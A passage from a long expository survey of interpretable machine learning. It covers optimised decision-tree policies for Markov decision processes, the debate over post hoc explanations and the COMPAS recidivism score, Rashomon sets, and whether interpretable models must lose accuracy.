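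In one extreme case, a model with about a million states, dtControl's tree for an optimal policy has 393,000 tests. dtPAYNT, a search program by Andriushchenko and colleagues, found an equally good tree with no tests at all. It uses the same action wherever that action is available and a random one elsewhere. Anyone who judged the problem by dtControl's tree would think it much more complicated than it is.

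An analyst can avoid some of this trouble without a new algorithm by labelling each state with the whole set of best actions and counting the tree as right if it picks any of them. This works with discounting because any policy that always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$ is optimal. It can fail in problems without discounting where the only goal is to arrive eventually, because two equally good moves can undo each other and leave a robot stepping back and forth forever.

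Sometimes the only optimal policy is complicated. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of a slippery maze where the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. It steers the robot away from a staircase of walls in one corner and makes poor moves on the rare occasions when the robot slips into that corner. The walk is about 4% longer, but the tree has at most three tests instead of as many as 15.

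### Larger problems

dtPAYNT reaches larger problems than OMDT because it can discard many trees at once. It takes a set of trees and asks how well a policy could do if, in each state, it could use any action that some tree in the set would choose there. Ordinary methods answer this quickly because the policy doesn't have to be a tree. If even this freer policy does no better than the best tree found so far, dtPAYNT discards the whole set. If a tree in the set can express the policy, that tree becomes the new best. Otherwise dtPAYNT splits the set and repeats the process on each part.

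With 20 minutes per run, dtPAYNT and OMDT did about equally well on ten smaller problems. On the 11 larger ones, which had up to 10,000 states, OMDT never did better than dtPAYNT at any depth from 1 to 8, and often did much worse. But dtPAYNT can fail when every good tree is deep. In a larger maze, its tree was 1/25 the size of dtControl's but scored only 0.76.

In such cases it can help to start from a copy. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, dtPAYNT found no good small tree by itself. Andriushchenko and colleagues then gave it dtControl's exact tree, which has 236 tests, and had it replace one branch at a time with a smaller one. After 30 minutes the tree had 22 tests and had lost less than 1% of the optimal performance. On another protocol, the same procedure only cut the tree from 841 tests to 452, which is still far too many to read.

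Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl2+ε*, go further in combining copying with a check on performance. The user sets a permitted loss, $\varepsilon$. The program starts from a solved policy that lists several optimal actions per state, drops states that don't matter, fits a tree, prunes it, and calculates exactly how well it performs. If the loss from pruning exceeds $\varepsilon$, the program falls back on safer steps. For a robot crossing a hillside where it sometimes slides down, the old dtControl produced a tree with 33 nodes, counting leaves. Dropping irrelevant states reduced this to 21 with no loss. Allowing the chance of success to fall by 0.001 reduced it to five. Under this smaller tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down.

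At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, nearly half of the benchmark problems needed only a single leaf. But $\varepsilon$ is an absolute amount, and in a safety problem 0.01 can be a large increase in risk. If the optimal policy fails once in 1,000 runs, a tree within 0.01 of it may fail 11 times in 1,000. The user has to choose $\varepsilon$ relative to the original risk.

SPOT, the method by Xiong and colleagues, simplifies the search by improving a tree in rounds. Each round holds the current tree's values fixed, finds the tree that would gain most if it made only the next decision and the current tree made the rest, and then computes the new tree's values. Because those values are fixed during the search, the states affect each other only through the tree they share, so several processors can divide the work.

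SPOT provably reaches an optimal policy if some permitted tree can express one and every state has a positive weight. The proof doesn't cover problems where no small tree can express an optimal policy, which is where optimising the tree directly can help most.

The results are mixed. Xiong and colleagues gave SPOT and OMDT an hour each on nine problems, with trees of depth 3. SPOT did better on five and worse on four. When it started from a tree OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five, worse on three and the same on one. The paper reports gains as percentages, which can mislead when the starting score is close to zero. A gain of 506% on one network protocol is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, which is hardly better than acting at random. The gain of 1,202% on another protocol is more meaningful, because the score rose from 0.05 to 0.64. SPOT also found a tree for the tiger problem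 that scores 0.84, so the search, not the small size of the tree, limited OMDT to 0.52 in the earlier study.

### Searching without a model

OMDT, dtPAYNT and SPOT all need a complete list of states and transition probabilities. VIPER needs only a simulator and a teacher. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) needs only a simulator, but the simulated system must be deterministic.

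Their program goes through the possible trees in order and runs each one, but skips any tree that would repeat an earlier run. Suppose a tree tests whether some quantity is at least 1, and the smallest value that passed the test during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 can't change any decision, so the program goes straight to 3. For balancing a pole with trees of depth 2, skipping repeats cut the number of trees to run from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from 3.1 seconds to 0.2.

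The time still grows steeply with finer thresholds. In a task where a weak car must be driven up a hill, increasing the thresholds per feature from five to 20 raised the average time for trees of depth 3 from 6 seconds to 446. The guarantee also covers only the thresholds and starting states that the user supplies. The method does not apply to a queue with random arrivals.

Ciocan and Mišić give up the guarantee in order to allow for chance. They grow one tree from the top, as CART does, but choose each new test to increase the average reward as much as possible over a sample of recorded or simulated runs. They don't use an optimal policy, so the tree has no labels to copy. They applied this method to options that can be exercised on any of several dates, where the holder must decide when to stop waiting and take the payoff.

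On both synthetic data and data from the S&P 500, the trees earned more than two leading methods whose policies are hard to read. Those methods are approximations too, because the exact problem is too large to solve with many stocks, so beating them doesn't mean beating an optimal policy. On a simpler problem with one variable, where Ciocan and Mišić could compute the optimal policy, the trees were optimal or very close to it.

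### What the optimised tree explains

A tree that makes the decisions describes exactly what the system does. But it may describe the unrestricted optimal policy less accurately than a tree trained to copy that policy. On the large frozen lake, the optimal policy often crosses the right-hand side, while OMDT's tree gets its higher score by keeping to a different route. A reader who took the tree for a summary of the optimal policy would get the route wrong.

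Xiong and colleagues found sensible hunting tactics in one of their tiger trees, such as waiting when the antelope is trapped near a wall. These tactics come from a tree with eight leaves, and the optimal policy outperforms every tree they found. The tree doesn't show what the optimal policy does differently. Likewise, the ventilator tree doesn't show how the unconstrained policy saves another 5.6 lives.

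Ciocan and Mišić say their aim differs from that of Bravo and Shaposhnik, who wanted to find out how interpretable optimal policies are. Answering that question requires starting from the optimal policy, and copying it, with ties handled properly, is a reasonable first step. If people will use the tree to make decisions, the evidence favours optimising its reward directly whenever the problem is small enough, or at least using reward to check and improve a copy.

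An exact search can still show that no optimal policy fits in a tree of a given size. On the smallest frozen lake, OMDT's tree scores 0.96, which is below the optimal score, and Vos and Verwer prove that no tree of depth 3 with the same features does better. If CART had copied an optimal policy poorly, that would have been much weaker evidence, because CART might have missed a good tree, or the solver might have returned a complicated policy when a simple one was just as good.

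## Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

Rudin objects to explaining black boxes with a second model, whatever the problem, and writes that such "explanations must be wrong."

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must differ from the original model somewhere, because an explanation that matched it everywhere would equal the original, and people could use the explanation and discard the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and someone who can't tell which cases are wrong can't rely on it in any of them. Rudin adds that someone who can't trust the explanation can't trust the black box either. She thinks it is more important that a surrogate can match nearly all of the black box's outputs while using quite different features.

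### Exact trees and short programs

A tree with one test reproduces the optimal threshold policy for the five-state queue in every state, so it is a post hoc explanation with no errors. Rudin anticipates such apparent counterexamples, noting that if a perfect explanation existed, the original model would have been interpretable. On this view, the policy for the queue was never a black box, and neither is a table of ten billion rows if it follows a threshold.

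This keeps the claim true but makes it less useful. An analyst who has just computed a huge table doesn't know whether a simple rule lies behind it, and fitting a tree is one way to find out. The claim that explanations must be wrong is no reason to avoid looking for one, because the analyst can learn whether the claim applies only by looking.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a version of this claim that doesn't depend on what people call a black box. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Suppose the shortest program for some policy has 1,000 bits. A 900-bit program can't match the policy in every state, because it would then be a shorter program for the same policy. Any explanation simpler than the policy must therefore differ from it somewhere.

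Most possible policies have no short exact description. There are at most $2^{k+1}-1$ programs of $k$ bits or fewer, so fewer than $2^{51}$ programs have 50 bits or fewer. With 100 states and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ possible policies, so fewer than one in 500 trillion has an exact description that short.

Optimal policies aren't a random sample of these functions, however. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the function, not on how a computer stores it, so a policy that admits jobs below a threshold is very simple even when stored as a table of ten billion rows. The theorem allows a short, exact explanation of that policy.

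It also allows explanations that would help nobody. "Run value iteration on this model and take the best action" is an exact description of an optimal policy, and it is short if the model is short. Rao equates Kolmogorov complexity with the mental effort needed to understand a function, but nobody could use that sentence to predict the gate's behaviour without doing the calculation. A policy can therefore be simple by this measure and still have no small tree. The theorem is also hard to apply to a particular policy, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

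### Wrong a tenth of the time

Suppose no small tree is exact and the best one agrees with the policy in 90% of states. Rudin's worry about the other 10% is serious when people can't run the black box, either because they only have a tree posted on a wall or because the model is secret. But anyone who can run it can compare its output with the tree's in the case at hand. For a solved Markov decision process, an analyst can also print every exception next to the tree.

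Distrusting the black box because its explanation is unreliable is harder to justify. An error in a surrogate tree is evidence against the tree, but it doesn't make the policy's decisions any worse. People can use the Bellman equation to prove that a policy is optimal for its model. Predictive models have no such proof, but people can check their predictions against what happens. Rudin's inference works for someone whose only reason to trust the black box was the explanation. That may well be true of many defendants and patients, who can't run their own tests.

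Comparing outputs also has a limit, because an explanation can give the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin's example is a score that American courts use.

### Race and the COMPAS score

COMPAS is a proprietary score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its owner calculates it from a 137-item questionnaire, and courts use it in decisions about bail and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, for racial bias. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression fitted to 6,172 of these defendants. It predicts whether a defendant's score was medium or high rather than low from race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, type of charge and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely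 than white defendants to get a higher score.

The 45% is for men aged 25 to 45 who have no prior offences, face a felony charge and don't reoffend. Under the fitted coefficients, a white man in this group has a 17.9% chance of a higher score and a Black man has a 25.9% chance, which is 45% more. With five prior offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.4%, which is only 26% more.

Rudin treats this regression as a surrogate for COMPAS and objects to the conclusion that COMPAS depends on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that captures the effect of age badly can use race to compensate. It may then predict the scores well even if COMPAS never uses race.

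Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested the documentation's description of COMPAS as a weighted sum in which the score changes by a fixed amount per year of age. They plotted the raw scores against age and examined the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers. If the documentation were right, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, they fall by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, 0.032 per year up to 50, and 0.021 per year after that. After subtracting this curve from the raw scores, the researchers concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

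Rudin and colleagues say ProPublica's analysis assumed that the effect of age is linear. It actually used three age bands, but wide bands can cause the same problem. On the curve they fitted, the age component falls by 0.82 between ages 25 and 45, while ProPublica's regression ignores age differences within that band. If the Black defendants in the band are younger on average, the coefficient for race will include some of the effect of age.

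The reconstruction is also incomplete, because Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers behind two of the five subscales used to compute the scores (work and education, and substance abuse). They acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses. Their evidence that COMPAS may not use race undermines a confident claim that it does, but it doesn't establish how COMPAS works.

The regression was poorly suited to describing COMPAS's calculation anyway, because one of its inputs is whether the defendant reoffended in the next two years, which COMPAS could not have known. Including this input makes sense if the question is whether defendants who went on to behave alike had received similar scores. ProPublica called race "quite predictive of a higher score" when describing its methods, which fits that question. But it told readers of its news story that the test had "isolated the effect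 of race", which is easy to read as a claim about what drives the score.

ProPublica also found, without using the regression, that among defendants who didn't reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received medium or high scores. It got these figures by counting wrong predictions, so a faulty surrogate can't undermine them. Rudin and colleagues dispute their meaning on other grounds, and show that a model based only on age is just as unfair by this measure.

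Rudin proposes that people stop calling such models explanations and call them "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends". Any of these names would suit the regression and most surrogate trees. Renaming a tree removes the suggestion that it reveals how the policy works, but doesn't make it accurate. The faulty tree that admits a third job would still summarise the queue's policy incorrectly.

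### Same actions, same computation, same reasons

Someone who offers a tree as an explanation might be claiming that it chooses the same actions as the policy, that it carries out the same computation, or that it gives the reasons for the actions. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

Suppose the five-state queue has a warning light that comes on whenever there are two or more jobs in the system. The controller logs the light, the number of jobs and its own actions, but it uses only the number of jobs to decide whether to open the gate. CART can produce a tree with 100% fidelity over the logged states by testing either whether there are fewer than two jobs or whether the light is off. If the bulb then fails while there are two jobs in the system, the tree that tests the light predicts that the gate will open, but the controller keeps it shut.

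Both trees matched the controller's actions on the log, but only the tree that counts jobs used the right feature. An analyst who has the controller's program can find this out by running it on cases where the two trees predict different actions. An explanation of COMPAS that uses race could be wrong in the same way as the tree that uses the light, but nobody outside the company can run that test on COMPAS.

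Even the tree that counts jobs may not compute actions the same way as the controller. The controller might look up each action in a table, or store the values of $Q^*$ and pick the action with the larger value. Neither method uses a threshold. The difference hardly matters to a customer at the gate, because the tree and the controller always choose the same action. The operator can also remove the difference by installing the tree as the controller.

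Installing the tree still doesn't explain why its decisions are optimal. Whether to admit the third job depends on the fee and on the future value lost by admitting it, and neither number appears in the tree. Solving the queue again with different fees shows that the same tree is optimal for any fee between about 3.8 and 5.5, but that at a fee of 6 the server should admit the third job. A manager who has only the tree can't work out which fees would change the decision.

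An inherently interpretable policy has the same limitation. Anyone can follow the ventilator tree that excludes patients who score 11 or more at intubation, but the tree doesn't show why the cutoff is 11, which depends on the penalties and the survival data. Rudin's alternative guarantees the same actions and the same computation, because people read the model that makes the decisions. She says she uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works.

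A more modest requirement is that an explanation should add information about the function beyond the prediction itself. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds this idea throughout the literature on post hoc methods, although researchers rarely discuss it openly. The exact tree for the queue meets the requirement. Someone who sees the gate reject a job when two are in the system learns from the tree that the gate would also reject one with three or four in the system.

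### Surrogates as idealised models

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) accepts most of what Rudin says about fidelity. Fleisher grants that surrogates compute a different function from the original and sometimes give different outputs, but denies that this prevents them from providing a significant degree of understanding.

The argument rests on a comparison with science. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. They do, but the law is still roughly accurate at low pressure and high temperature, and students who learn it understand gases better. A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher lists three benefits: they make a model simple enough to grasp, they mark factors that make no difference, and they isolate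 one causal pattern from many others.

Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method for explaining one output at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the black box on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In one case it showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. The linear formula revealed this fault even though it worked nothing like the program.

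This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an unfaithful explanation can't teach us anything, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate is a good idealisation. Fleisher admits that many current uses may lack adequate support, because different methods often disagree about which features matter and some can be manipulated.

Fleisher's account of understanding suggests a way to tell good surrogates from bad ones. On this account, understanding requires information about causal patterns, that is, how the output responds when someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. In the queue with the warning light, the two trees are equally simple and match the log equally well. But only the tree that counts jobs describes a causal pattern, because adding a second job shuts the gate and unscrewing the bulb has no effect on it.

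Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also argues that falsehood alone isn't the problem, but wants evidence that a given falsehood is harmless. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution saved computing time by assuming that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much farther. The assumption overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed it. The gas law, by contrast, leaves out interactions that barely affect its answer under the right conditions.

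Sullivan considers two main tests of an explanation. In the "map" test, the explanation must give the same output as the black box for every input. In the "elimination" test, one removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the black box still makes the same decision. An explanation may need to pass both, because manipulated models can produce explanations that match the outputs but hide the features that matter. In an experiment that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the black box in just under 85% of cases. Sullivan knew of no experiment that used the elimination test.

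Solved policies are unusually easy to test in both ways, because an analyst can look up the action in every state. The fitted tree for routing fluid to one of two queues passes the elimination test, because neither the tree nor the optimal policy uses the queue lengths. In the corridor with one bend, the tree that always goes forward does not use the cell number. It fails the test despite its high fidelity, because the optimal policy depends on the cell number to turn at the bend.

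Sullivan says an evaluation should begin with the purpose of the explanation. If a customer wants to know whether the gate will open, every disagreement between the tree and the policy counts, but a designer who wants to know what drives the reward can overlook disagreements in states where the two actions are nearly tied.

The audience matters too. Physicists can use the gas law safely because they know when it fails, but people reading a decision tree posted on a wall don't know its exceptions unless someone lists them. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, adds that explanations can deceive without malicious intent when technical limits, readers' biases and an organisation's priorities combine.

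The comparison with science also holds only if the surrogate represents something in the black box, which it doesn't always do. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) discusses a study in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring explanations for untrained models. Those models had learned nothing, so the explanations can't have been idealisations of what they had learned.

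*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a predictor and measures how much worse that predictor is than the black box. The difference was small on the datasets it used, and the paper concludes that its results are some evidence against Rudin's advice, but not conclusive. It also raises the objection that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons. The tree that tests the warning light is an example, since it would score perfectly on the log.

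A more relevant check in the paper's software fits LIME to a black box whose output always rises with a certain feature, and confirms that LIME gives this feature a positive weight. Such a check could reveal a problem with LIME, but it can't prove that LIME is right about a black box nobody understands.

### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, set Rudin's objection aside and suppose that a model predicts some phenomenon perfectly and has a perfectly faithful explanation. They argue that a scientist still couldn't conclude that the phenomenon works as the explanation describes. Accuracy shows that the model's outputs match what happens, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model, but the model may still reach its outputs by a different process from the one that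 produces the phenomenon.

Oh and Jin therefore reject what they call the strong reading, in which an explanation reveals how the phenomenon actually works. They accept a weak reading, in which it suggests a hypothesis, but only with outside support, such as independent theory or an experiment.

The reasons for an action are easier to find for an optimal policy than for a trained network, because people wrote down the rewards and transition probabilities of the Markov decision process. Those reasons are in the model, even though the tree leaves them out. People still have to check whether the model fits the real hospital or server, and they can't do that with a tree. Bravo and Shaposhnik's search for thresholds and indices fits the weak reading well, because the tree suggests a structure and the support for it comes from a separate mathematical proof.

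### Evidence for each option

Miller's complaint in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) applies to both Rudin's side of the dispute and her opponents'. Both usually start with a computer's recommendation and then help a person understand where it came from. Miller cites experiments in which post hoc explanations or interpretable models did little to improve people's decisions, though a few studies found otherwise. Miller proposes that the computer instead present evidence for and against each option the person is considering, without necessarily recommending one.

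The table of action values for the queue contains some of this evidence. With two jobs in the system, the tree outputs only "reject". The table shows that a manager with a special reason to serve the next customer can do so for an expected loss of 0.14, if later decisions are optimal. Turning a customer away from an empty system would lose 1.05. A small tree contains neither number, whether an analyst copied it from the optimal policy or optimised it directly.

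Rudin raises a similar difficulty about COMPAS, whose scores don't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges have to combine the score with the seriousness of the crime themselves, and because the model is secret, they can't tell how much that seriousness should raise or lower the score. Publishing the formula would help more than a faithful summary of past scores, which wouldn't show how much weight a new fact deserves.

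Miller intends the proposal for important, infrequent decisions by people who are accountable for the result and have time to explore the options. Doctors rationing ventilators are accountable, but they may not have the time. When a gate opens and shuts many times a minute, nobody has time to weigh evidence about each job, so the action values are more useful to the engineer who reviews the rule than to the staff who work with it.

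## Do interpretable models have to perform worse?

Rudin advises using interpretable models instead of black boxes, and she calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She makes this claim mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or blood pressure. On such data, she sees little difference in performance between complex methods like neural networks and much simpler ones, as long as analysts prepare the data well.

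Some of Rudin's evidence comes from her own projects. When she and her colleagues predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. They gained much more by reading the models, finding problems in the data and correcting them. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin and Shaposhnik entered an interpretable model instead. The team won a prize, and Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes.

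### Three rules against COMPAS

Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS (certifiably optimal rule lists) produced the list by minimising

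$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.005, CORELS keeps a rule only if the rule corrects at least 0.5% of the training cases. Unlike CART, CORELS optimises the whole list together. It uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists without trying them, so it can prove that no other list scores better. This took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

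*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares the accuracy of CORELS and COMPAS on ten test sets. CORELS averaged 66.5% and COMPAS 66.0%. Each had a standard deviation of nearly two percentage points across the test sets, so the difference is negligible.

This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about whether complex models predict better, because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it without any standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published the formula. Both methods are also wrong about a third of the time. More relevant evidence comes from studies Rudin cites, in which standard machine learning methods predicted recidivism about as well as interpretable ones.

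### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. If there are enough of these models, at least one is probably simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this precise. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error on the training data is close to the lowest error achieved:

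$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $\hat{L}$ is the training error, and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest training error. The Rashomon ratio is the share of $\mathcal{F}$ in the Rashomon set.

As a first illustration, they treat the simple models as a random sample from a larger class. If 1% of the larger class is good, a sample of 526 models will include a good one more than 99% of the time. But in the real datasets they measured, good models were far rarer. Among decision trees of depth 7, good trees made up only about $10^{-37}$ percent of the class even when the ratio was large. A random sample would need roughly $10^{39}$ trees to have a decent chance of including a good one. Since 20 yes/no features allow at most 128,000 trees of depth 2, luck can't explain why small trees so often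 do well.

Their main theorem relies on two other conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and the loss must be smooth, so that a small change in a model's predictions changes its error only a little. A simple model close to a good one is then nearly as good, and a large Rashomon set can contain many of them. The first condition already assumes most of the conclusion. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

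They also tested the idea on 38 datasets with five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to large collections of trees. Whenever the Rashomon ratio was large, all five performed within about five percentage points of one another, but they sometimes also performed alike when the ratio was small. Comparing standard methods is still a quick check for an analyst. If several perform about equally well, it is probably worth searching for a simple model that matches them.

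However, the experiments set a generous tolerance, $\theta$, of 5%, so a model could make 50 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than the best one and still count as good. A large Rashomon set at this tolerance doesn't rule out a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy that would matter to a hospital.

### The role of noise

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that many datasets have large Rashomon ratios because their outcomes are noisy. For example, two defendants with identical records may behave differently because one finds a job, and no model given only their records can predict which one will.

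Noise makes the measured error of a model less reliable. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, its error on a single case has a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. If noise then flips 20% of the outcomes at random, the model is wrong in 26% of cases and the variance rises to 0.19. Training results then predict performance on new cases less well. An analyst who checks the model on held-out data sees that it does worse there than in training, and switches to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share are good. In the paper's experiments, cross-validation, a standard form of this check, selected shallower CART trees after noise was added to four real datasets.

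In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) now makes noise an explicit condition, saying that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. But she accepts that enormously complex networks dominate in language and in image recognition, where she sees no such noise because a picture of a chair always contains a chair.

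### Recent comparisons on tables of data

People have long claimed that simple models do nearly as well as complex ones. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Whether the difference matters depends on the decision.

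*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The methods differed considerably in how well they predicted numbers. The best were symbolic regression and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature and can include a few pairs of features. Decision trees of depth 6 or less did worse, and linear models were near the bottom. Most methods' performance overlapped on yes/no questions.

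Rudin argues that Breiman saw a trade-off partly because he judged decision trees by CART, which doesn't search for the best tree. Billa and colleagues included a method that does, but in the yes/no tasks its results overlapped with those of ordinary greedy trees. They tested no black box, so their results show that some interpretable models beat others, but not whether the best of them do worse than a black box, or by how much.

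Additive models lose performance on datasets dominated by interactions among many features, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. In the XOR problem from the experiments with OMDT, neither feature is informative alone, so a sum of one curve per feature does no better than guessing. Adding a term for the pair solves the problem, but the same thing can happen with five features at once, and a term for all five would be impossible to read from a plot.

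Black boxes do lead the current rankings. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested methods including EBMs and linear models on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. The best results came from combining many models of different kinds into a predictor that no person could follow. By late 2026 the benchmark covered 99 methods. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, ranked 11th with an Elo rating of 1,676. A random forest, which averages many trees, is set at 1,000 on this scale when run with default settings.

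Elo ratings come from chess and measure how often one method beats another. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means winning 91% of comparisons, so a lead of 676 means winning about 98%. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one. If one method makes 19.9 errors per 100 cases on every dataset and another makes 20.0, the first wins every time. TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's. Here it would be 0.5% for the second method. A high Elo rating alone doesn't refute Rudin's claim that the differences are small.

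Interpretability, the other side of the trade-off, has no agreed scale. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) remarks that interpretability is even harder to quantify than to define. An EBM with 50 curves and a list of three rules are both interpretable by common definitions, but the list is much quicker to read.

Rudin suggests that organisations introducing a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Anyone could then see whether the black box is more accurate in that case, without settling whether interpretable models perform worse in general.

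### Why policies are different

In a fully specified Markov decision process, a small tree can't win. Every tree is one of the policies that the optimal policy was chosen from, so for any set of trees $\mathcal{T}$,

$$V^*(s_0) - \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} V^T(s_0) \ge 0.$$

The loss is zero if some tree in the set is optimal from that starting state, and positive otherwise. OMDT's trees showed that seven tests are often enough to make the loss small.

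Noise gives no reason to expect a surrogate tree to perform almost as well as the optimal policy here. Jobs arrive at the five-state queue at random, but the Bellman equation averages over the arrivals, so each state has a fixed optimal action. Copying a solved policy is therefore, in Rudin's terms, a problem without noise, like recognising a chair.

The smoothness condition can fail too. In the corridor with one bend, the tree that always goes forward is very close to the optimal policy but gets no reward.

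When actions tie, a solved problem can still have many optimal policies, and some may need much smaller trees than others. This is a Rashomon effect without noise, and it depends on the structure of the problem.

### When a tree can beat the table

The comparison changes when an analyst has to estimate the model from data. Suppose there are 100 types of patient and two treatments. Treatment A works for 60% of patients of every type, and treatment B works for 50%. The analyst doesn't know these rates and has records of ten patients of each type on each treatment.

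If the analyst picks the treatment with the better record for each type separately, B will look better than A by chance in about 25 types and tie with it in another 16. With ties broken at random, the resulting table prescribes B for about 33 types, and the overall success rate is 56.7%. A tree with a single leaf assigns everybody the same treatment. Because it is fitted to all 2,000 records pooled together, it almost certainly prescribes A, which succeeds 60% of the time.

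Within the estimated model, the table looks better than the tree because it fits all the chance variation in the records. The tree does better only on new patients. That advantage would disappear if B were truly much better for some types, or if the analyst had thousands of records for each type.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* gives a general bound for prediction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

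$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and $|\mathcal{F}|$ the number of models. Take 807 cases, the number of patients in the ventilator study, and a probability of 95%. If there are 1,000 candidate rules, the last term is about 8 percentage points. If there are $2^{100}$, one for each way of assigning two actions to 100 states, it is about 21 points. The larger class may contain a better rule, but the data give less assurance that the rule which looks best is good.

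Grand-Clément and colleagues found that adding age to their ventilator model brought no gain. In simulation, however, their unconstrained policy saved more lives than the tree, so the study is better evidence for using few features than for restricting the policy to a small tree.

### Mazes without a trade-off

*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that a decision tree can perform as well as any other policy in one family of problems. In these problems, an agent moves one step at a time along a $d$-dimensional grid towards a goal and must go around $k$ obstacles. Every obstacle is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and each step has a reward of $-1$. Some optimal policy is then a decision tree whose depth grows no faster than $\log k + 2^d$. The tests in the tree may use weighted sums of the coordinates.

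In their proof for two dimensions, Mansour and colleagues extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and add two lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either entirely free or entirely blocked. Since the agent moves only horizontally or vertically, many routes between two points have the same length. They use this to show that some shortest route always runs from one crossing of the lines to the next.

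A standard shortest-path algorithm can then find the distance from every crossing to the goal. The tree first locates the agent's rectangle by binary search, halving the number of possible strips with each test. For each of the rectangle's four corners, it then adds the agent's distance from the corner to the corner's distance from the goal, and it sends the agent to the corner with the smallest total. Within a rectangle these distances are linear in the agent's coordinates, so the tree needs slanted tests to compare them.

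The result depends on measuring complexity by depth. With 20 obstacles there are up to 41 lines in each direction, which form 42 strips. Finding the right strip takes six tests in each direction, and comparing four corners takes three more, for a depth of about 15. But there can be $42 \times 42 = 1{,}764$ rectangles, and the construction treats each one separately. A person could follow a single decision through such a tree, but could hardly take in the whole policy. In higher dimensions depth also becomes a problem, since there are $2^d$ corners to compare, or 1,024 when $d$ is 10.

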